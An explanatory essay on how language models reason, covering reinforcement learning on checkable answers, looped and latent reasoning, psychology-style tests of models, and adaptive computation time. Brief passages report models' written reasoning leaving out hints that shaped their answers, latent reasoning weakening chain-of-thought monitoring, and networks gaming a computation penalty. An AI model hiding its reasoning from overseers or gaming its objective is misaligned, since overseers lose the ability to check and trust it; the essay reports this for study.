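In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google gave a language model a few worked examples, with every step written out, before each question. The model imitated them, writing out its own steps before answering. On school maths problems, this raised the score of PaLM, Google's largest model at the time, from 18% to 57%. Small models gained nothing and sometimes did worse. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found the same year that the examples were unnecessary. Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" raised an OpenAI model's score on an arithmetic test from 18% to 79%.

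Neither group changed any weights, so the models must already have learned something about step-by-step reasoning from the text they were trained to predict. Prompting could bring this out, but even PaLM failed on more than two fifths of the school maths problems.

### Training on answers that a program can check

According to *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026), what mainly separates reasoning models from earlier language models is their training, because predicting the next word does not explicitly teach a model to reason. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was the first widely known model of this kind. OpenAI reported that it improved both with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think, but did not publish the method. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its own in January 2025, with its model R1. The training repeats four steps:

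1. The model receives a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a maths problem with a known result or a programming task with tests.
2. It writes several complete attempts, each with a chain of thought and a final answer. The attempts differ because the model picks each token partly at random.
3. The program rewards each attempt, for instance with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It does not grade the steps in between.
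4. Training changes the weights so that attempts with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

DeepSeek's version compares each attempt with the others on the same problem. If r is an attempt's reward, its advantage is

A = (r − average r) / (standard deviation of r)

and the size of the change depends on A. Suppose one attempt in four is right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the right attempt gets 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If three in four are right, each right attempt gets only 0.58, because the model hardly needs the encouragement. If all four are right, or all four wrong, there is nothing to compare and the model learns nothing. The problems therefore have to be hard enough to fail sometimes and easy enough to solve sometimes.

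DeepSeek first applied reinforcement learning to a base model, which had only learned to predict text. Its score on the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from about 16% to more than 70%. Its chains of thought grew much longer during training, and it began to check its results and return to earlier steps, although training did not directly reward either. The network's layers and connections stayed the same, and only its weights changed.

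### What limits written reasoning

A single forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps of calculation it can perform. In *What is neuralese and why is it bad?*, Linch (2026) calls the result of one pass a snap answer. A model can get around the limit on steps by writing down intermediate results for later passes to build on.

The drawback is that reasoning becomes serial, because each pass must wait for the previous one to finish. Fan, Svete and Lee (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, timed a model with three billion weights on school maths problems. Writing the chain of thought took 339 of 384 milliseconds, even though the steps were compact expressions. When the steps were full sentences, it took 964 milliseconds.

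The text also carries little information from one pass to the next. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 can carry at most 17 bits, while the network's state at that position consists of thousands of numbers. Later passes can look up some of those numbers through attention, but only at a similar depth. The layers above layer 20 can use what layer 20 computed at an earlier position, but the first 20 layers can use it only if the model writes it down. The output of the last layer affects later passes only through the chosen token. The model also cannot erase what it has written, so a wrong step remains in the input for every later pass, even if the model adds a correction.

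### How far it went

Language models kept improving quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a successor to the grid puzzles on which HRM was tested, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Raschka also found GPT-6 Astra well ahead of its predecessor in practically every category, including writing, maths and coding.

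Astra's score can't show what an ordinary transformer can do, because Astra may not be one. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes a report by The Information that OpenAI had built it with a new architecture, though Raschka treats the details as rumour. An older, smaller comparison is more useful here because it follows the same network before and after training. Qwen2.5-32B solved 61% of 500 competition maths problems as a base model and 96% after reinforcement learning.

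### What the training changes

Those figures come from *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), in which Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues asked whether such training teaches a model new kinds of reasoning step or only when to use steps that the base model already had. They tested this by trying to turn a base model into a reasoning model without retraining it.

The researchers first recorded the internal states of a trained model while it wrote out its reasoning, and grouped its sentences by these states. Between 5 and 15 groups were enough for each model. The sentences in a typical group might all check an intermediate result, all go back to an earlier step or all set a subgoal. For each group, the researchers then looked for a category vector, a list of numbers that makes the base model produce that kind of step when added to its internal state.

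The experiment combined the two models. The base model generated the text, and the trained model processed it at the same time. Whenever the two predicted different next tokens, the trained model's internal state determined which category vector to add. The reasoning therefore had to come from the base model, with the trained model supplying the timing. The table gives results for the 500 competition problems. The last column shows the share of the gap between the base model and the trained model that the combination closed.

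| Base model | Its further training | Base alone | Combination | Trained model | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Distillation from R1 | 66.5% | 68.1% | 93.4% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distillation from R1 | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
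| Qwen2.5-32B | Both | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

On three sets of maths problems, the combination closed about 76% of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning, while changing only 5 to 12% of the tokens. It closed 11% for distilled models, which were trained to imitate the written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it can already carry out, whereas distillation also teaches it new ones.

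Their controls support the first half of this conclusion. The full combination closed about 77% of the gap on two sets of problems, for both a small and a large model. Choosing the category at random reduced this to 20–28%, and using random vectors made the base model worse than it was alone. Intervening at random positions left the small model slightly worse than before, but the large one still closed 28% of the gap.

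The conclusion about distillation is less secure. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their method may have failed to find the right vectors for the distilled models. All four models trained only by reinforcement learning belong to one family, Open-Reasoner-Zero, which started from Qwen2.5 base models. The categories also suit mathematics better than other subjects. The combination cannot replace training, because it needs the trained model running alongside it to choose when to apply the vectors. But other work also suggests that the change made by training is small. Venhoff and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ward and colleagues in which minimal additions to a base model's weights recovered 73 to 90% of a reasoning model's performance.

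If this is right, most of the ability came from predicting text, including many written proofs, solutions and arguments. Reinforcement learning then added something like a switch inside the chain of thought that controls when the model checks a result or starts again. Whether models can also identify the questions that need a chain of thought is a separate problem.

### What is left of Bengio's prediction?

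This history suggests that deliberate reasoning needed no new architecture. A standard transformer went from 61% to 96% because its training changed, without modules, a workspace or a slow network. In *AI shifts toward 'slow thinking' as agent era approaches*, Lee (2026) reports that Ed Chi of Google DeepMind describes the move to reasoning models in Bengio's terms, as a shift from System 1 towards System 2. But the same network both answers immediately and deliberates.

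Bengio was right, at least at the time, that scaling up existing methods would not be enough, since a base model trained on trillions of tokens still failed two fifths of the problems. The dispute is over what had to be added, and there are several ways to defend his view.

One defence is that the text serves as the small workspace he described. Each thought has to pass through a channel of a few bits, and the whole network can then use the result at every later step, much as a global workspace broadcasts its contents. But the workspace is not small, since a model can reread everything it has written. Even if the defence holds, no new architecture was needed, because any model that reads its own output already has this workspace.

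Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, apply the same idea to people. They model a person as a pretrained language model that completes patterns on a global workspace. In their account, rules that a person can state, such as laws, work like text in the model's input, and the person follows them by deliberate reasoning. Habits, such as how far to stand from someone in conversation, are stored in long-term memory, which works like the model's weights. They offer this as an alternative explanation of the evidence for dual-process theories, in which one mechanism produces both automatic and deliberate behaviour. The theory concerns social norms and does not test reasoning, but it resembles the view that human deliberation is quick processing run repeatedly on its own results.

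Another defence of the prediction is that training on checkable problems was the missing inductive bias. Goyal and Bengio did say that such biases can lie in how a network is trained as well as in its structure, and gave pretraining on unlabelled data as an example. Rewarding right answers does favour some solutions over others, but if every successful way of training counts as an inductive bias, no result could have proved the prediction wrong. The specific assumptions on their list also give this defence little support, because a reward for the final answer does not specify sparse dependencies or local causes. Only their assumption that people can put the important variables into words has an obvious counterpart in a chain of thought.

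A stronger reply is that the method has worked best on tasks where a program can check the answer. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on these tasks and on open-ended ones. They had leading AI agents do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Narayanan attributes this to limitations in creativity and judgment, among other things, and thinks they might be overcome soon.

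The gap between models' performance on checkable problems and on open-ended ones doesn't show that the architecture is at fault. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and nobody has a program that can reliably tell a good research idea from a bad one, so a network with modules and a workspace would have the same problem. An architectural explanation would be more convincing if a new design, trained on the same checkable problems, did better than a transformer on open-ended ones.

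Bengio also hoped that the right structure would let networks learn from far fewer examples, as people do. Reasoning models are not a test of this, because they are first trained on enormous amounts of text. The base models of the Qwen3 family, for example, were trained on 36 trillion tokens.

### Reasoning in hidden states

The main architectural alternative today is latent reasoning, in which a model carries out its intermediate steps in its hidden states, the lists of numbers inside the network, instead of in written text, and writes only the answer. Coconut, an early method of this kind, feeds the last hidden state back into the network in place of a token. A looped transformer goes further and runs the same layers several times before it produces any output, as TRM and other small puzzle networks do.

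In theory, looping can save many steps. A looped transformer with extra blank positions can work out whether one point in a network can be reached from another by following arrows, using a number of loops that grows only with the logarithm of the distance. Roughly, one loop can establish what is reachable in two steps, the next doubles that to four, and ten loops cover about a thousand. Writing the route out one token at a time takes far longer. The saving is possible because the search can be done in parallel, which is not true of all calculations.

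Until 2026, latent reasoning matched written reasoning only in very small models, and fell further behind as models grew. Fan and colleagues narrowed the gap with a system called LOTUS. It inserts 150 blank positions between the question and the answer, in six blocks of 25, with one block for each step of a solution. It then runs the whole language model over all the positions at once, six times, adding each round's output to the next round's input. During training, each block has to match the corresponding step of a written solution. After training, the model answers without writing out the steps.

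The table compares methods applied to Llama 3.2 with three billion weights on school maths problems. SIM-CoT is the best of the earlier latent methods that Fan and colleagues ran at this size.

| Method | Problems solved | Thinking time per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 38.3% | None |
| SIM-CoT | 62.3% | 163 ms |
| LOTUS | 70.0% | 133 ms |
| Written chain of thought | 71.5% | 339 ms |

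LOTUS came within 1.5 points of written reasoning in two fifths of the time. When the written solutions used full sentences, the two scored about the same (68.1% and 68.4%), and LOTUS's reasoning was almost seven times as fast. The score fell to 63.3% without the requirement to match written steps, and to 22.7% with one loop instead of six at test time. A seventh loop did not improve the score.

These results show that a model can carry out the reasoning in a short chain of thought without writing it out, but not that it can learn to do this without written examples. LOTUS learned from hundreds of thousands of written solutions, so it is closer to distillation than to an alternative source of reasoning. It also has room for only six steps, which is enough for 99% of these problems. Difficult mathematics can take thousands of steps, and a model that writes out its reasoning can keep adding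 them.

Hidden reasoning is also a safety concern. As Linch points out, people and weaker but more trusted models can read a written chain of thought and check it, which is why the reports about Astra alarmed safety researchers. LOTUS remains fairly readable. When Fan and colleagues converted its hidden states into words, the top guess was the right token of the written solution 71% of the time. But they had trained the states to match those tokens, and training a model only on its answers would do nothing to keep the states readable.

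### What looping is worth at equal cost

Bengio co-authored *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), one of the largest experiments with looped language models. Its Ouro models, a version of which appeared in the comparison with Mimir, have 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights and run all their layers four times for every token. The smaller one solved 82.4% of the 500 competition problems, compared with 59.6% for the base model of Qwen3 with four billion weights.

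This reduces the number of weights but not the arithmetic needed to produce an answer. Running 1.4 billion weights four times takes about as much arithmetic per token as running 5.6 billion once, which is more than Qwen3 needs. The two models were also trained on different data, and Ouro's included worked solutions. In tests on artificial data, looped and ordinary models stored about the same amount of knowledge, roughly two bits per weight, but looped models were better at combining facts.

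Ouro did not replace written reasoning either. Zhu and colleagues made its reasoning versions by training the models on 8.3 million further examples, mostly maths and programming, and these versions write chains of thought as usual. Reinforcement learning brought no significant gain. One difficulty was that the standard software for quickly generating attempts is built for models that use the same number of layers for every token, whereas Ouro can stop looping early.

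Fairer tests hold the computation equal. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained 116 language models in which the number of layers run per token was always 20, but some of those layers were repeats. They found that the effective size of a looped model is

effective weights = weights used once + r^0.46 × weights in the loop

where r is the number of loops. If a repeated layer were as good as a new one, the exponent would be 1. At 0.46, four loops make the looped weights worth 1.9 times their number, for four times the arithmetic. A looped model with 410 million weights predicted text as well as an ordinary one with 580 million, but cost as much to train as one with a billion. Changes to this baseline moved the exponent in both directions. Tracing the error back through only the last few loops, much like HRM's training shortcut, lowered it to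 0.38, and a different architecture with richer connections between loops raised it to 0.65.

Later studies recovered the lost performance with a mixture of experts, a design in which each token uses only a few of many interchangeable blocks of weights. A looped model can then use narrower layers to offset the extra computation, and experts to replace the missing weights. *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026) found that looped models with experts slightly outperformed ordinary transformers but did worse than unlooped models with experts.

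*SMELT* (2026) reports a clearer benefit from looping. Its models run the middle half of their layers twice, and it compares them with unlooped models matched on computation per token, total weights and the memory needed for long texts. In models of up to 54 billion weights, looping reached the same accuracy in predicting text with 6.8 to 18% less training computation. The gains were largest on programming code, and two loops were better than three or four. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) also found savings with two loops, in models trained on unusually large amounts of text for their size. *Parcae* (2026) reports that extra loops at test time bring diminishing returns.

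These studies mostly measure how well a model predicts text, but Schwethelm and colleagues note that looped models tend to do relatively better on reasoning tests. Looping may therefore help reasoning more than the savings in training suggest. So far, though, looping has brought modest gains for the same amount of computation, while reinforcement learning raised the score of a transformer with an unchanged architecture from 61% to 96%.

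## Do language models show the two kinds of thinking that people show?

Language models are convenient subjects for psychologists' tests because researchers can often switch their written reasoning on and off, which they can't do with a person's thinking. Around 2022, the best models were more likely than people to make the mistakes that psychologists attribute to intuition. Several current models avoid these mistakes even with written reasoning switched off. However, longer reasoning can introduce errors, and a model's written reasoning may leave out part of what led to its answer.

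### Reflection problems in 2023

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, compared 455 people with ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT. They wrote 50 new versions of each of Frederick's three reflection problems, because earlier researchers had used the originals word for word and the models had probably been trained on both the problems and their solutions. An earlier report on the project, *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023), gives an example in which a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together and the food processor costs $40 more than the rice cooker. The rice cooker costs $80, but the tempting answer is $160. The table shows the published results for all 150 problems.

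| | Correct | Tempting wrong answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |

The smallest models mostly gave nonsensical answers, such as GPT-1's "a lot". Tempting wrong answers became common only in larger models, rising from under 5% of answers to between 70% and 90% in the largest GPT-3 models. These models could do the arithmetic. Hagendorff and Fabi found that GPT-3 solved every bat-and-ball problem once they removed the "more than" phrase, which leaves a simple subtraction. In the original versions, it had been solving this easier problem instead, as people seem to do.

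Hagendorff and colleagues tested how much written reasoning helped the models. Asking GPT-3 to use algebra reduced its tempting errors from 80% to 29% and raised its correct answers from 5% to 28%, but GPT-3 also made many more errors of other kinds. The ChatGPT models wrote out some reasoning for most problems, so the researchers asked them for the shortest possible answer with no explanation. ChatGPT-3.5 did about as well as before, and ChatGPT-4's correct answers fell only from 95% to 88%.

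In the two-response experiments, 75% to 88% of people's correct final answers followed a first answer that was already correct. A rough equivalent for ChatGPT-4 is the share of problems it solved with reasoning that it also solved without, which its two scores place between 87% and 93%. For GPT-3 the share is at most 18%, since it solved only 5% of the problems directly and 28% with reasoning. The older model's results thus fit the classic account, in which deliberation corrects a wrong intuition. ChatGPT-4's results are closer to what Bago and De Neys found in people, although it was right far more often.

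Practice may explain the difference. When Hagendorff and colleagues put solved examples before each question, the accuracy of GPT-3's direct answers rose from 2% to 92% on the widget problems with two examples, and from 0% to 78% on the bat-and-ball problems with 30. De Neys thinks people also acquire correct intuitions through practice. However, a model can solve the lily-pad problems by subtracting one from the total time, so correct answers after practice don't show that it understands exponential growth.

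*(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, from 2024, however, reports that most of the models' wrong answers on its reasoning tasks did not match the mistake people typically make. GPT-3.5 made the human mistake most often, but only in 21.7% of cases.

### Current models and "direct" answers

Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfectly Imperfect*, gave two four-item reflection tests to 473 adults and to several recent models. On one of the tests, which was newly assembled, people gave the tempting wrong answer 41% of the time and some other wrong answer 23% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with extended thinking off, got every item on both tests right in all four of its runs. Each run simulated 471 participants with different personalities, including some whom the instructions described as unreflective. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave one tempting answer in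 2,400.

This is weaker evidence than 150 fresh problems would be, because the participants all answered the same eight problems. The new test also doesn't fully rule out memory. Depending on the item, 5% to 32% of the human participants had already seen it, so the models may have seen some of the items too.

Another difficulty is that a model with thinking off can still reason in its answer. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) therefore counts any readable text before the final answer as possible reasoning. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, told 29 open-weight models to show no working and found that they still answered at length a third of the time. They compared these answers with forced ones, which they began on the model's behalf and cut off after a few words. With a chain of thought, the most accurate of the 36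 models they tested gained 2.7 percentage points over the answers it gave when told to show no working, and 16.0 points over its forced answers.

The share of problems that a model already solves "directly" depends heavily on how researchers obtain the direct answer. A model asked to answer directly may still reason, while forcing it to do so may put it at a disadvantage by making it answer in an unfamiliar way. The choice of method also reversed which of two models gained more in about one pair in five. Ariel and colleagues add that the companies' flagship models no longer let users switch reasoning off, so nobody outside those companies can compare the models' performance with and without it.

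### Which errors does thinking remove?

Belief bias persists in some models and has nearly vanished in others. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models on syllogisms in which logic and belief agreed or conflicted. Twelve models did better when logic and belief agreed. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Gap in points | Logic and belief conflict | Logic and belief agree |
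|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.4 | 98.6% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 7.9 | 91.8% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 12.5 | 82.5% | 95.0% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 28.0 | 58.3% | 86.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.6 | 53.6% | 85.3% |

The same calculation for the psychology students in Kosourikhina and Handley's study gives a gap of about 25 points, though the students judged different arguments. The Qwen model in the table writes a chain of thought and is still as biased as the students, so a thinking mode does not always prevent the bias.

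Comparing the same model with and without extended thinking is more informative. *DERELAB* (2026) tested whether models keep a conclusion when new evidence counts against it. This confirmation bias was statistically significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning, but turning on extended thinking suppressed it in Qwen3-32B. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), models with reasoning enabled generally did better on probability problems with counterintuitive answers, but misleading suggestions lowered the scores of even the strong models.

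Thinking can also improve results without removing confirmation bias. In *Failing to Falsify* (2026), 11 models tried to work out hidden rules by proposing tests of their guesses. They found many more rules in thinking mode, but they didn't look for disconfirming evidence any more than they did without it.

Some errors persist even when a model reasons before answering. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) studied how four models judge sources. The models trusted a source more when it described sound-looking methods, but its numbers hardly mattered. A source with statistically impossible results scored within 0.03 of one with valid results, whether thinking was on or off. Human deliberation also fails to correct an error when a person has no reason to check it, as with the answer of 10 cents in the bat-and-ball problem.

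Thinking may also strengthen a model's initial leaning. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) traced social biases through chains of thought in nine combinations of model and dataset. The model became more confident in a fair answer when no biased reasoning appeared, but later steps amplified any biased reasoning that did appear. Thinking resolved some biases and created others. This resembles Beucler and colleagues' account of biased people, who spend extra time gathering evidence with the same slant.

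### Do models register a conflict?

Delay and doubt are the usual signs of a competing answer in people, but in a model researchers can look directly at the probabilities of the two answers. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, did this with copies of the open OLMo 3 models saved at different points in training. They wrote 200 variants of each reflection problem and compared the probabilities of the correct answer and the tempting one (for example, answers of 0.05 and 0.1).

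The model with 7 billion weights favoured the tempting answer to the bat-and-ball and lily-pad problems throughout training. The model with 32 billion weights switched back and forth between the tempting and the correct answers. The switching was clearest in another test, where the larger model saw three solved addition and subtraction problems with the answers 1, 2 and 3, and then had to work out 68 − 60. The pattern suggests 4, but the correct answer is 8. The model was right 81% of the time after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion. Its results on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable over the same period.

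Wen and colleagues suggest that shallow and general ways of computing an answer compete for limited capacity, and that recent training data determine which one the model uses. This is a kind of conflict inside a network, and the gap between the two probabilities is much like the gap between two intuitions in De Neys's formula. Wen and colleagues call the correct answers "System 2 thinking", but the model reaches them without writing any reasoning, so in the psychologists' terms they are closer to competing intuitions. They used the probabilities to track changes during training and did not test whether a small gap makes a model think longer.

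Two other studies come closer to addressing that question. *The First Impression Problem* (2025) attributes some overlong reasoning to a model's initial leaning towards an answer. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) found that, on a new word-analogy task, misleading similarities in meaning hurt the performance of both people and models. In people, the interference also prompted step-by-step reasoning. Leibo and colleagues propose a theoretical link between people and models, in which a person feels conflict when many next steps are about equally likely. In a language model, this state would appear as high entropy in its probabilities.

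Models sometimes say outright that a document conflicts with what they learned in training. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) gave models such documents. Only about a third of the responses mentioned the contradiction, and these were much more likely to keep the model's original answer. Gemini and two open-weight models mentioned it substantially more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave the user, whereas Claude did the reverse.

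### When more reasoning lowers accuracy

Deliberation sometimes makes people worse at a task. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested the models of the time on enlarged versions of six such tasks from psychology, with and without a chain of thought.

| Task | Likely reason that thinking hurts people | Effect of a chain of thought on models |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether strings of letters follow a hidden grammar | The pattern is hard to put into words | GPT-4o fell from 87.5% to 64.4% |
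| Recognising a face among similar ones | A description loses visual detail | GPT-4o fell from 64.0% to 51.2% |
| Learning labels that have exceptions | People look for a simple rule | GPT-4o needed 12.5 rounds instead of 2.9 |
| Spotting a contradiction | Explaining it away makes it less noticeable | GPT-4o rose from 53.2% to 93.9%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 73.2% to 68.2% |
| Judging how far to fill a glass so that it spills at a given tilt | Imagining the movement works better than words | No significant change |
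| Choosing the best of four apartments | There are too many facts to remember | Mostly gains, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet rising from 81% to 95% when the best was clearly better |

The third task shows how reasoning can hurt performance. Each list had ten vehicles, and one feature predicted the label for eight of them. Each vehicle also had a unique licence plate, so a model could look up its label from earlier rounds. GPT-4o did this by the second or third round when it answered directly. With a chain of thought, it kept applying the general rule and still got only about eight out of ten right after 15 rounds. Telling it firmly to match licence plates removed the disadvantage, so the harm came from the strategy it adopted, not from reasoning itself.

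The last three tasks differ because people and models have different limits. The apartment study overwhelmed people's working memory with 48 statements shown for four seconds each, while a model can reread every statement. Liu and colleagues note that they had to change the tasks for models, which might also explain some of the mismatch. Still, psychology helped predict where reasoning would fail. They compared their 50 results with 378 earlier comparisons of direct and step-by-step answers, and none of 100,000 random samples from the earlier set showed as large an average loss from step-by-step reasoning.

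A drop in accuracy on such tasks is not always bad. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the idea that tests of implicit bias measure learned statistical associations, much as the hidden-grammar task does. Reasoning weakened these associations too, but only on some tests.

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks to find out when longer reasoning makes answers worse. In the simplest, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant facts about probabilities, and asks how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but was right only 85 to 90% of the time with long reasoning. When the distraction was computer code, its accuracy fell to about 80%, while OpenAI's o3 improved with more reasoning.

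In another test, models had to predict students' grades from their habits. Claude Opus 4 relied on study time, the best predictor (correlation 0.73), when it answered directly, but gave more weight to sleep and stress as its reasoning became longer. A few worked examples largely corrected this. Gema and colleagues also disguised trivial questions as famous puzzles. One began like the birthday paradox, with a room full of people and the probability that two share a birthday, and then asked how many rooms there were. Models often recognised the paradox and tried to solve it, so they also gave a tempting wrong answer, but reached it through reasoning.

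Gema and colleagues measured the effect in two ways. They varied the model's reasoning budget, and they also let it reason freely five times per question and compared its shorter and longer attempts. Accuracy often fell more with the second method. DeepSeek R1, for example, fell from 70% to 30% on the counting task with five distractions. But an attempt may be long because it has already gone wrong, so the first method gives better evidence that the extra reasoning causes the errors. On standard arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high however long the models reasoned.

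Later studies have found that longer reasoning can also reduce accuracy on more ordinary benchmarks. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a common pattern in which accuracy rises with the length of reasoning and then falls. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tracked individual answers and found that, beyond about 7,000 tokens, models changed answers from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. In about two thirds of the harmful changes, the model explicitly reconsidered a correct answer and rejected it.

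*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) interrupted six models at intervals during their reasoning and asked for an answer 16 times at each point. Accuracy at the end of the reasoning was 5.6 to 13.4 points lower than at its best point. The best point is known only afterwards, and the true loss is probably smaller because picking the highest of many noisy measurements exaggerates it.

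Other results are milder. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) compared the two modes of Qwen3 models and found little sign that thinking significantly reduced accuracy on its simple questions, though it slowed the answers. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that thinking can help with factual questions, but thinking longer adds little. In *BrainBench* (2026), a set of trick questions, extended thinking helped models understand what a speaker meant but reduced their accuracy on some everyday physics questions, where the first answer was sometimes right.

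### Is the written reasoning what produces the answer?

A chain of thought clearly affects the answer, since cutting it off or lengthening it changes the results, but it may leave out other things that affect the answer. Researchers test this by adding a hint to the question, such as a remark that the user favours option B. If a model switches to B because of the hint but never mentions it, its written reasoning is not a faithful account. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

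*Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) considered only chains of thought that did not mention the hint. It trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the hinted answer from the model's internal states at the end of the reasoning. For the Qwen and Gemma models, the probes identified the hinted answer more than 86% of the time. In one example, the hint was easy to detect at the start of Qwen's reasoning, harder in the middle and easy again near the final answer.

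A probe can show that information is present without showing that the model used it. But the result, combined with changes in the answers, suggests that some chains of thought justify an answer the model had already chosen. Wason and Evans reached a similar conclusion about how people explained their choices in the card task.

Written reasoning can be useful even when it is not always faithful. A model that has to multiply large numbers may need to write down the intermediate results and use them to reach the answer. But it can use a hint in the question without writing any steps. Written reasoning is therefore likely to be the most reliable account of how the model reached its answer on hard calculations, and the least reliable on questions the model could have answered directly.

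### What similar behaviour can show

When people and models make similar errors, research on people can help predict where models will fail. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) recommends using cognitive science to work out which problems are likely to be difficult for a model, and the results of Liu and colleagues show that this can work. But two systems may make the same errors just because the task is misleading in the same way for both. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that changing one word in a question about everyday causes and effects led people and models to make similar mistakes. This could be due to a shared mechanism, as the title suggests, or to models having learned from text written by people who make those mistakes.

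Internal measurements can mislead as well. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), probes distinguished three kinds of reasoning in a model's internal states with 100% accuracy, but only because the three sets of problems were formatted differently. Altering the internal states along the directions the probes had found showed no link to the model's reasoning. A probe that separated "System 1" from "System 2" states would need the same checks.

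Weatherhead and colleagues show that similar behaviour can come from different processes. When Claude Sonnet 5 played the simulated participants with its thinking mode available, it gave the tempting answer to 33.3% of the older test's items, the same rate the researchers estimated for people who had not seen the items before. Its tempting answers were also most and least common on the same items as people's. However, scores on the two tests had correlations of 0.88 to 0.97 in the models that made such errors, compared with 0.36 in people. Most of the tempting answers also disappeared when the researchers turned thinking off. People give these answers when they don't think enough, but the model seems to have needed its thinking mode to imitate them.

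## How can a machine be built to choose between fast and slow?

To choose between fast and slow processing, a machine needs to estimate how much further processing would improve the result and how much time and computation it would take. Russell and Wefald's rule is to continue only if the gain outweighs the time and computation used. Systems make this decision at different points. Some networks decide after every step whether to take another. Other systems check a finished quick answer before calling a slower program, or pick a model after reading only the question. The newest language models make the choice as they write.

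### Networks that learn when to stop

Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, added a halting unit to a recurrent network. After each step, the unit reads the network's state s and outputs a number between 0 and 1:

h = σ(W s + b)

W and b are learned in training, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The network keeps working on the same input until the halting numbers add up to at least 0.99. Its output is then an average of the outputs from all the steps, weighted by their halting numbers, except that the last step gets whatever is left of 1. If the unit outputs 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, the sum passes 0.99 at the third step, and the weights are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2.

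Training minimises

error + τ × (N + R)

where N is the number of steps and R is the last step's weight, so the example has a charge of 3.2τ. The constant τ is the price of a step. N changes only in whole numbers, so training cannot adjust it smoothly. It reduces R instead, by raising the earlier halting numbers until the last step is no longer needed. The network should therefore learn to continue when another step would reduce the error by more than τ.

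In one test, the network received a list of up to 64 ones and minus ones and had to report whether the number of ones was odd. Without extra steps it was wrong almost 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With τ at 0.03 or below, the average error fell below 5%, and in the successful networks the number of steps grew with the length of the list. On addition, the most efficient networks took about one step per digit. On sorting, the error fell from about 12% to about 6%, but the best networks used roughly nine times as much computation.

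The main weakness is that the time penalty, τ, is hard to set. When Graves set it too high on a test of logical operations, the networks took a single step and performed exactly like networks with no halting unit. When he set it low, some networks took more than ten steps on the easiest problems. He had to find good values by trial and error, and noted that a more principled choice would be possible if time and error had a common unit, such as money.

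Networks can also learn to avoid the penalty for computing longer. In one variant, Graves treated the halting numbers as probabilities and penalized the expected number of steps. The networks learned to keep the expected number low by setting the first halting number just below the stopping threshold, then continued computing. They made their later outputs so large that these dominated the average despite their small weights.

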